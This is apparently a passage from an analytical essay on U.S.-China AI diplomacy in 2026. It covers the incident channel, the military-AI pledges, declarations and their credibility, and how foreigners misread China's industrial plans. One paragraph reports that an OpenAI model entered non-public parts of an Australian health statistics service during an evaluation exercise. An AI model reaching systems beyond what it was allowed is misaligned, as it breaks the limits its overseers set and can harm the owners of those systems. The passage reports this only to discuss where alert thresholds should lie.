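The sentences are so similar that officials probably worked from a common draft. The differences in dates and verbs may come from editing or translation. An exchange in October would have met the American deadline and missed the Chinese one, but nobody would base a complaint on that difference.

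Trump introduced the term "super intelligence" after posting on social media that he disliked "AI." The White House said the two sides had agreed to use his term, as Berkowitz and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) both reported. Yet Xinhua used "AI" throughout its English list the following day. Xi may have politely accepted the term in conversation, but his government did not adopt it. The White House was telling Americans that their president had persuaded a rival to use his vocabulary, and Beijing could ignore the claim without consequence.

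The term "superintelligence" could still cause trouble. AI researchers normally use it for a system far more capable than people at almost everything, and many would deny that such a system exists yet. If an ordinary model caused an accident, an American official who wanted to keep quiet could argue that it involved AI but not superintelligence. This is unlikely to matter while both governments want the channel to work, but it could matter in a dispute, when they would need the channel most.

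Neither government put the AI agreement in a signed joint document. Hours before the White House released its fact sheet, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) observed in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments' matching lists did not change that. The Chinese list included a promise to conclude a memorandum of understanding on military crisis communication "as soon as possible," but it did not mention one for AI incidents.

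### November: two accounts of Shenzhen

On November 10, nine days before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent spoke about the dialogue at a National Committee on U.S.-China Relations gala dinner in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command," according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said Americans should "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. His prepared text said the incident channel would let either country promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models, according to the summary in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

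Xinhua's report on the same dinner was much warmer. Shi and Liu (2026), in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, quoted Bessent on the friendship between the two presidents. They changed "superintelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and left out both the warning about illusions and the plan to exchange testing methods. The American account is therefore the only source for the plan. Because the Xinhua article is in English, it is weak evidence of what Chinese citizens heard.

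After the Shenzhen meeting the accounts diverged further. In his CNBC interview on November 20, as quoted by AsiaOne, Bessent described the presidents' agreement on military AI in three ways:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

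The three versions would restrict an army to very different degrees. If a drone chose and attacked a single truck without asking anyone, it would break the first version but probably neither of the others, because attacking one truck is hardly a major operation. If a general approved an offensive and an AI system then picked a thousand targets, the third version would permit it because a person was involved in the launch, but the second might not.

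Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has only one sentence on AI. Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and should make sure that it "always remains under human control." Xinhua does not mention military decisions, and it presents the sentence as Xi's opinion. Elsewhere it says the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for the relationship, so Xinhua did distinguish agreements from remarks.

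Xi's sentence is broad enough to include weapons, and Bessent may have been describing a more specific exchange that Beijing chose not to publish. Chinese officials might want to keep their options open on autonomous weapons, or simply prefer general principles. But Beijing does not appear to have confirmed Bessent's version. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on November 28 that neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

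Bessent had a reason to emphasize the military pledge. Officials had said before the trip that it would produce no announcement on tariff cuts, and he offered no specifics about the trade discussion afterward, so the pledge gave him an achievement to report. He leads the American side of the AI talks and should know what the presidents discussed, but the Treasury does not command the military. A statement by the defense secretary, or an instruction to the armed forces, would have been better evidence of a commitment.

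### How the 2024 nuclear statement compares

In November 2023 the American and Chinese governments recognized a need for talks on AI risks, and they held them in Geneva in May 2024. China's delegation came from several state bodies, including its economic planning agency, internet regulator and industry ministry, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest and considers Biden and Xi's nuclear statement of November 2024 the most significant.

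| | Biden and Xi, 2024 | Trump and Xi, according to Bessent | Trump and Xi, according to Xinhua |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Military decisions, or only major operations | AI in general |
| Role for humans | Control | Involvement | Control |
| Who reported an agreement | Both governments | The American government | Nobody; Xi expressed a view |

Bessent's version covers far more weapons than the 2024 statement, but "involvement" is weaker than "control," because an operator who only approves a system's recommendations is still involved.

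The nuclear statement was credible partly because both leaders could keep the promise without changing any plans, since no leader wants to let a machine decide to start a nuclear war. For the same reason, it is a believable description of their preferences but not much of a concession.

A more demanding promise would be difficult to check. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) argues that states are unlikely to agree on limits to AI in nuclear weapons because verification would remain very difficult "even with highly intrusive inspections." It also argues that AI could strengthen human control over these weapons in some settings. A ban on all AI in nuclear command could therefore do harm. Biden and Xi avoided this problem by limiting their statement to the decision to use nuclear weapons.

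Both governments had published the promise, but the talks still lapsed until 2026, so the officials who negotiated it did not stay in contact.

### Chip controls and the speeches at home

The Commerce Department issued new chip controls on November 16, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The controls also cover chips in overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power. After the trip, Bessent said this remote access "has been curtailed."

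Neither government had promised anything about chips in the September texts, so the chip controls do not prove that the talk of cooperation was insincere. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) had recommended in July that the dialogue exclude export controls and focus on shared technical dangers, such as cyberattacks and unreliable models. On that view, a government can restrict a rival's chips and still want a warning when one of the rival's models goes wrong. The controls do show that the dialogue had not led to any restraint toward China in the wider competition. Xi held the meeting anyway, which suggests that he did not expect any.

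The leaders' domestic rhetoric is harder to reconcile with the two governments' later agreement to discuss the risks of AI. In the weeks before the September summit, Trump dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity as a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China. The Chinese leadership and media it backs accused Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, of "fearmongering" to help the United States. Each government told its own public that warnings about AI served the other country.

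Both leaders took a small political risk by softening this rhetoric, since critics could quote their earlier words. But neither had promised his public that he would refuse to talk, and Trump remained free to oppose new rules. He was reluctant to add guardrails, so a dialogue suited him because it let him respond to public worry about AI without regulating an American company.

### An incident channel without public instructions

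The channel for reporting AI incidents is the most concrete part of the September agreement. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on November 17 that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert. The article also cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

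An incident in June 2026 shows how hard it is to set a threshold. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The harm was small, but if the service had been Chinese, an official who found an American model inside a government system might have suspected espionage. A threshold based on damage would not have required Washington to call Beijing, while one based on the risk of misunderstanding would have.

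A government also has to want to make the call. Suppose, with invented numbers, that admitting an accident does it 3 units of harm through embarrassment and lost secrets, while staying silent does it 50 if the rival mistakes the accident for an attack. It should then report the accident if the chance of that mistake is above 6 percent (3/50). The channel is therefore most useful for accidents that the other country is likely to notice anyway, and it would do little to reveal even a very dangerous failure inside a closed laboratory.

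Older hotlines give reason to doubt that a U.S.-China channel for AI incidents would work in a crisis. According to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, American calls to Beijing went unanswered after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the collision of two military aircraft near Hainan in 2001. China also left a defense telephone link unused during the House speaker's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023. That link requires 48 hours' notice for a call, which is far too slow for responding to an AI system spreading through computer networks.

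The other checkable promise was the November exchange. As of mid-November the governments had announced no separate date for it, and neither appears to have reported since then that it took place. Officials may have met quietly, or may count the conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange. A delay of a few weeks would be weak evidence of either government's intentions, and the presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If that meeting also produces no date, staffed office or definition of an incident, there will be much less reason to take the agreement seriously.

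### Empty words or a modest commitment

A skeptic can explain everything so far as domestic signaling. Trump got a new name for AI and an achievement to announce, and Xi got to appear as the American president's equal partner. Neither had to restrain a company or a weapons program. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) called the one-page Chinese statement of September "light on details," and the details were still missing two months later.

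Other analysts see some value in the agreement because it is limited. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, cite the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea. They conclude that Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue if it meets regularly, keeps to a narrow subject and offers both sides something useful. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make the relationship more durable.

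Both governments would lose from a war that started because somebody misread a software failure. In Farrell and Gibbons's terms, speaker and listener want the same outcome, so each can believe the other when it says it wants a communication channel, even if saying so requires no sacrifice. This reasoning does not apply to a pledge to keep humans involved in military decisions, because a country that secretly broke the pledge might gain an advantage in battle.

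Some parts of the 2026 texts therefore deserve more trust than others. Both governments published the promise to talk and to set up a channel, and both have a reason to keep it, although they have not shown that the channel works. The exchange of testing methods is an American expectation. The military pledge is one official's description of a private conversation, and it would be hard to prove that a Chinese general had broken it.

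### Who signed what, from 2023 to 2026

Governments join and leave joint declarations easily, as the wider record shows. The table includes the AI summits and the separate meetings on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM).

| Meeting | Signatories | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 countries | Signed | Signed |
| AI summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
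| AI summit, Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign |
| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 countries | Signed | Did not sign |
| AI summit, Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | Did not sign | Signed |
| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 countries present | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| AI summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries | Signed | Signed |

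Even the number of signatories is uncertain. Santucci, in *Paris AI Action Summit*, counts 61 signatory countries at the Paris summit, while Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *The Paris AI Summit*, count 57 states along with bodies such as the United Nations. Governments can add their names later, and some lists mix states with organizations.

The subject of the AI summits also changed. Britain called its meeting a "safety" summit and France called its own an "action" summit, which CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* interprets as a shift from safety to the adoption of AI. Tasioulas and his coauthors welcomed the move away from existential threats, although they considered Paris a missed opportunity for governance. A rising number of signatures is therefore poor evidence of stronger commitment, because the promises in successive declarations can get weaker at the same time.

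The United States and Britain, two of the countries most involved in the earlier safety summits, did not sign the Paris declaration. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, blamed the declaration's lack of substance, telling Euronews (2025) that "this weakness led countries not to sign." His explanation partly fits the British government, which complained that the text lacked practical clarity and neglected national security. It fits the US government badly, because Vance complained in Paris about too much regulation. eTrade for all, by contrast, credited the summit with bringing clarity to the global debate.

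The United States refused to sign in Paris and A Coruña, which suggests that it expected signing to cause trouble, either from critics at home who dislike international rules or from foreigners who would later quote the text. If it had expected no consequences, it might as well have signed to please the host. It had endorsed the military declarations of 2023 and 2024 under Biden, so the change of president mattered here, as it did for executive orders.

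The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security launched on November 9, 2026. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate," but they accepted no deadlines or common limits on risk.

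Including companies solves one problem described earlier, that a government cannot promise access to models it does not control. But a French promise to share alerts covers few of the most advanced models, and the American companies' signatures do not commit the US government.

Talks on autonomous weapons have moved more slowly but might eventually produce rules that bind states. On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting at the United Nations in Geneva agreed to begin drafting international rules. Experts have two years to produce a text, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The governments left open whether the rules would be legally binding. The United States had wanted a five-year process to reach a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also opposed binding rules.

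This decision commits governments to negotiate but does not restrict their weapons. It is still more useful than another declaration of principles, because drafters have to define terms such as "human control" that Bessent and Xinhua could leave vague. A government's objections to a definition also show which weapons it wants to keep.

### Do repeated declarations lose their credibility?

The philosopher Luciano Floridi argues in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* that AI governance has too many principles, declarations and advisory bodies without binding authority. He compares the result to the fable of the boy who cried wolf, whose neighbors stopped responding to his alarms.

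The declarations offer some support for this. In 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at the military summit signed, compared with about 60 at each of the previous two. Governments raised the alarm about safety at Bletchley Park, but within fifteen months they held a summit about adoption. A new American president's dislike of international rules and growing commercial interest in AI could also explain both changes. Attendance in New Delhi was also large, so governments had not lost interest in declarations in general.

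Credibility concerns what listeners do, so counting signatures cannot show whether a declaration is credible. A direct test would compare governments' defense plans, or companies' investment plans, before and after a declaration. If the fifth declaration changed those plans less than the first, Floridi would have good evidence that repeated declarations lose credibility.

The fable of the boy who cried wolf also depends on neighbors who can see that there is no wolf. Suppose a government has kept five of its ten clear pledges, so a listener gives its next pledge a 50 percent chance of being kept. If the government then makes ten more clear pledges and breaks them all, its record falls to five out of 20, or 25 percent. If the ten new pledges are instead too vague for anyone to tell whether the government kept them, the listener has no reason to find a later, precise pledge less believable,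 unless the listener takes vagueness itself as a sign of bad faith.

Nonbinding talks have also sometimes preceded further steps. A decision to draft rules on autonomous weapons followed thirteen years of discussion, and the nuclear statement followed the Geneva talks of 2024. Neither case shows that the talks caused the outcome, but both count against the idea that every additional meeting makes the next one less credible.

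Scoring by outside groups could make broken promises easier to see. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto checks whether members of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, carry out their summit commitments. For each commitment, researchers give a member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none. They average the scores and can convert the average to a percentage, with −1 as 0 percent and +1 as 100 percent.

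With eight members, counting the European Union, an AI pledge would score 75 percent if four members complied fully and four partially, because the average would be 0.5, or if six complied fully and two did nothing. A company worried about those two countries would need the individual scores. A member can also earn full marks for a policy it had planned before the summit, so the score measures whether members' behavior matched the promise, not whether the promise changed their behavior.

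Even this method requires a commitment specific enough to check. If France had promised an incident-reporting office by a certain date, researchers could check whether it had funded one. They would struggle to fault any signatory of the Paris Call for refusing outside testing, because the signatory could always reply that testing was not appropriate.

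## Two ways of misreading an announcement

Governments misread each other's announcements in two opposite ways. Some take a message meant for another country's own voters or officials as a threat or promise to them. Others recognize the domestic audience but wrongly conclude they can ignore the message. Foreign readers of China's industrial plans made both mistakes, sometimes about the same document.

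### How Washington read the 2017 plan

China's State Council addressed its July 2017 AI plan to ministries and provinces. That November Eric Schmidt, who chaired both Google's parent company and a Pentagon advisory board, told an audience of American security officials and researchers that he had read it. According to his summary in CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), China would catch up by 2020, be "better than us" by 2025 and "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030. He stressed that "the [Chinese] government said that."

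The Chinese government had set goals, not made forecasts, and its goal for 2025 was to lead the world only in some areas. Asked for his own forecast, Schmidt said the two countries might be level in five years. He also had a domestic purpose. He used a text meant to mobilize Chinese officials to argue that the United States needed more research funding, easier immigration for scientists and a national AI strategy, and he said he did not care whether fear or leadership brought Americans to act.

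Others moved further from the original. The Washington Examiner headline *Google: China's military plans to 'dominate' artificial intelligence* turned a plan for the whole economy into a military one. CNAS's *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017) moved the date for leading the world from 2030 to 2025.

Schmidt later chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. In its 2021 report, the commission wrote that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans," according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The commission recommended federal money for chip factories and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 included $52 billion in chip subsidies.

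In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) explains that China "has announced its intent to become the world leader in AI by 2030."

Companies invoked the Chinese threat in Congress to argue against restrictions on technology. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would mean "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors." *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, finds that industry representatives linked unrestricted AI development to American values and that several senators then adopted the argument. A House Republican quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) said that "we are in an arms race with China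 for artificial intelligence."

Boine points out in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* that the Chinese plan never mentioned the United States, and that Canada had announced its own ambition for global leadership four months earlier without alarming Washington. But Canada is an ally, and the Chinese drafters did describe AI as a focus of international competition. The officials who wrote the 2022 rule reported the 2030 goal accurately, and a government deciding what to sell a military rival has good reason to consider what that rival wants to build. The error was to treat the plan's goals as a timetable and its instructions to Chinese officials as a challenge to Americans.

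### "Made in China 2025" disappears from the news

In May 2015, China's State Council published "Made in China 2025", a plan to upgrade ten sectors, from robots to aircraft, but few Americans noticed. Chen's *“Made in China 2025” Unmade* counts over 1,400 articles mentioning the plan in *People's Daily* and Xinhua from 2015 to 2017. Five American news outlets published 17 such articles between 2014 and 2017.

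In March 2018 the US Trade Representative mentioned the plan 116 times in a report that led to tariffs on Chinese goods. Trade talks in early May ended without a deal. By Chen's count, the two Chinese outlets nearly stopped covering the plan on May 17, publishing only about 40 more articles on it over the following year.

Chinese officials also changed what they told foreigners. A Western diplomat quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *Facing US blowback, Beijing softens ‘Made in China 2025’ message* (2018) said they now described the most contested parts as proposals by academics. Some said promoting the plan so loudly had been a mistake. In December, Beijing left the plan's name out of new guidance to local governments, according to The Daily Star's *Beijing eases back on 'Made in China 2025' amid trade talks*.

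Washington had asked Beijing to stop subsidizing the industries, and talking about them less did not meet that demand. Chen calls the silence a "concession in perception" and notes that the same outlets used the related phrase "core technology" more often afterward. Five of the 40 remaining articles concerned relations with Europe, where Beijing apparently considered the plan less sensitive. A foreign government that judged Chinese policy by the number of mentions would have concluded in mid-2018 that Beijing was abandoning the plan.

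American officials had better grounds for alarm here than with the AI plan. One target was for Chinese suppliers to hold 70 percent of the market for basic components and materials in strategic industries by 2025. Foreign suppliers would lose whatever share Chinese ones gained, whether or not Beijing was addressing them.

### A reassurance that left foreigners out

A domestic message can also alarm foreigners who understand it correctly. In 2013, President Obama reassured Americans that the PRISM surveillance program did not apply to US citizens. This alarmed people abroad, who rightly concluded that it applied to them, since the program collected international email traffic.

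Kerry lists among the consequences a call for a "European internet" by Angela Merkel, then the German chancellor. The Obama administration later declassified many documents and, in 2014, added safeguards to foreign intelligence surveillance, but distrust continued. An official drafting a reassurance could catch this problem by rereading the draft from the perspective of someone it leaves out.

### How a misreading can feed an arms race

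Misreadings are most dangerous when each government would hold back if it expected the other to do the same. The table gives invented payoffs for one government deciding whether to race for more powerful AI.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Government holds back** | 4 | −2 |
| **Government races** | 3 | 1 |

If a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival is racing, holding back is worth 2.8 on average and racing 2.6, so it holds back. If it then mistakes a speech meant for the rival's voters for a declaration of intent and raises its estimate to 35 percent, holding back is worth 1.9 and racing 2.3, so it races. The rival then has a good reason to race too, and both end up with 1 instead of the 4 they would each get if both held back. Racing becomes the better choice above 25 percent, so a fairly small misjudgment can be enough to start a race.

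Something like this may have happened after 2018. Mischer, in *Made in China 2025*, a commentary for MERICS, writes that China embraced an all-out national effort to become self-reliant after American restrictions on the technology companies Huawei and ZTE. But self-sufficiency was already one of the plan's aims in 2015, so the restrictions probably strengthened the effort more than they caused it.

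Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned early, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), that talk of an AI race and an actual race both carry risks, such as encouraging developers to cut corners. They accepted that such talk partly reflected real changes, including China's announced ambitions.

In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh went further, arguing that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects remains one (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win," he writes, and he finds the stronger versions of the story almost only in the West. He thinks the real race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, is mainly between American companies. Many of those who promote the story stand to gain investment or lighter regulation from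 it.

Transformer reported in May 2026 that the "AI Plus" opinions do not mention AGI or superintelligence, and that the Chinese government has not concentrated the country's computing power, as a large state project to build AGI would require. It also described a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, just after the White House released the AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance," made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

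These findings come from a few overlapping sources. The Transformer article is based largely on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) relies on his work for the same point. The omission in "AI Plus" is also weak evidence, because instructions to provinces about adopting AI would not reveal a secret project. The lack of concentrated computing power is more convincing, since very large data centers are hard to hide. Rendall and colleagues are suitably careful, writing that China does not obviously seem to be racing to superintelligence, "at any rate in public."

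### The reply that the race is real

Other analysts think the language simply describes what is happening. The historian Niall Ferguson, writing for the Hoover Institution (2026), sees "two barely controlled AI races," one between companies and one between the superpowers. CSIS's *Tokenpolitik* describes a contest to build the data centers, power plants and models that other countries will use. In July 2026, after more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had asked Washington to help slow the pace, Beijing showed no sign of wanting to slow down, according to *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026). In 2018, Xi had told officials to take "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies."

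The evidence for competition over markets, chips and military technology is strong, but it does not show that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first and dominate the world with it. Speakers use the word "race" for both kinds of competition. An accurate description can also change behavior, because the government in the example above reacts to its estimate of the rival's plans whether or not that estimate is right.

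The reply is strongest if China would race whatever the United States did. Holding back would then leave Washington with a payoff of −2 instead of 1, and gentler language would not help. Some go further and argue that racing is safer. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a comfortable American lead would leave time to make advanced AI safe. Rendall and colleagues answer that he assumes China would not start a war to prevent the lead, and that Washington would use the lead to work on safety.

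American voters do not seem to put AI leadership above everything else. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports broad support for staying ahead. But when Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* asked voters to choose in April 2026, most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead.

### Plans that foreigners dismissed

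Some American readers made the opposite mistake with the 2017 plan. CNAS reported that year that people in the military and Silicon Valley had "scoffed" at it, believing Chinese researchers could only copy.

"Made in China 2025" met similar disbelief. Addison predicted in *Why the Made in China 2025 road map to hi-tech supremacy* (2018) that the plan would miss its deadline, partly because foreign technology had become harder to acquire. That December the Bloomberg columnist Trivedi wrote that there was "little to fear" from it. In March 2019 China's former finance minister, Lou Jiwei, told reporters that the plan had been "a lot of talking but very little was done," Lo reported in the *South China Morning Post*.

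China later carried out much of it. In *Made in China 2025*, Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian (2025) compared results with the "Green Book," more than 250 detailed targets that an advisory body published in 2015. They found that China had broadly met its goals in about half the sectors and made large gains in most of the others. They work for a commission that advises Congress on the security risks of trade with China, so they may be inclined to take Chinese successes seriously. Mischer is more reserved about some sectors.

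| Sector | Blaugher and colleagues | Mischer |
|---|---|---|
| Electric and other new energy vehicles | Met or exceeded most goals | Highly competitive; 90% of the home market in early 2024 |
| Medicines and medical devices | Met or exceeded most goals | Still dependent on imports |
| High-tech ships | Met or exceeded most goals | 70% of new commercial shipbuilding orders in 2024, but too few Chinese-made parts |
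| Trains | Missed export goals but became a world leader | Highly competitive; half the world market in 2022 |
| Chips | 16.6% self-sufficient in 2020, against a goal of 50% | Still without the most advanced chipmaking technology |

Meeting a target does not prove that the plan caused the success. China was already on course to dominate shipbuilding and electrical equipment before 2015. The chip sector is better evidence that Beijing was serious, even though it missed its targets. State-led investment there had passed $150 billion by 2024, much more than the government would have needed to spend if it only wanted to impress its citizens.

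A text written for a government's own officials can be better evidence of what the government wants than a diplomatic speech, because it was not written to persuade foreigners. In that respect it resembles what Jervis calls an index. But the advantage shrinks once the writers expect foreigners to read it. Before 2018, Chinese officials had little reason to think Americans were following "Made in China 2025." Afterward they wrote with Washington in mind, so the older texts were better evidence of what they wanted.

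The claim that academics were behind the contested parts shows how a government can mislead foreigners with a partial truth. The claim probably referred to the Green Book, which Beijing calls non-binding and which drew on advice from 48 academics and more than 400 people from industry. But a vice premier had publicly endorsed the book, so a diplomat who accepted the explanation would have underestimated the plan.

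### Can the approach be proved wrong?

A skeptic can object that domestic signaling explains any statement after the fact, so it doesn't help a foreign government decide what to expect. An analyst can attribute a tough statement to a nationalist audience and a mild one to investors. If the government later keeps its word, the analyst can say the announcement was also sincere, and if it doesn't, that the announcement was only for voters.

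This is a fair criticism of much commentary on AI diplomacy, including the reading of the 2026 Trump-Xi agreements in which both leaders gained at home from whatever they published. Analysts can address it by writing down, before the outcome is known, what each interpretation predicts. The next table does this for the US-China channel for reporting AI incidents, using invented probabilities and a deadline of June 30, 2027.

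| Public event by the deadline | Chance if the channel is mainly domestic signaling | Chance if it is a working commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Both governments name an office to run it | 20% | 80% |
| Both publish the same definition of an incident | 10% | 50% |
| Either government confirms a test call | 10% | 60% |
| Either leader praises the agreement at home | 80% | 80% |

The last row can't test the two interpretations because both predict the same thing. The other rows can count against either one. No single failed prediction would be conclusive, though, because the governments might still set up an office in secret.

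An analyst can grade such forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If both governments name an office, the domestic-signaling forecast scores 0.64, or (0.2 − 1)², and the commitment forecast scores 0.04. Otherwise, the scores are reversed.

The approach also has to beat a simple rule of thumb. If only 20 percent of such pledges led to a named office, someone who knew nothing about audiences and always answered "20 percent" would average a Brier score of 0.16 (0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04). Studying the audience is worth the effort only if it averages a lower score across many announcements. Analysts would have to choose those announcements in advance, because memorable cases such as "Made in China 2025" do not show how often dismissed plans succeed.

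A few people made public predictions about China's plans. In Schmidt's version of the 2017 plan, China would be "better than us" by 2025. Judging by CAISI's tests that September, this did not come true for language models. Addison was right about chips but wrong about several other sectors. Trivedi's "little to fear" is too vague to score. The best forecast came from the unnamed diplomat, who said of the plan in June 2018, "They won't stop doing it." That prediction rested on separating what Beijing said to foreigners from what it was doing at home, but one correct forecast is not enough to show that this approach is reliable.

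Most research on announcements, including work by Bareis and Katzenbach, Radu, and Zeng, has interpreted texts that governments had already issued. The G7 Research Group's compliance scores could supply the outcomes for a proper test of forecasts, but someone would still have to record the forecasts. Chen looked for a pattern in how Beijing changes its media coverage under foreign pressure, and concluded that more cases were needed before such a pattern could help predict China's actions.
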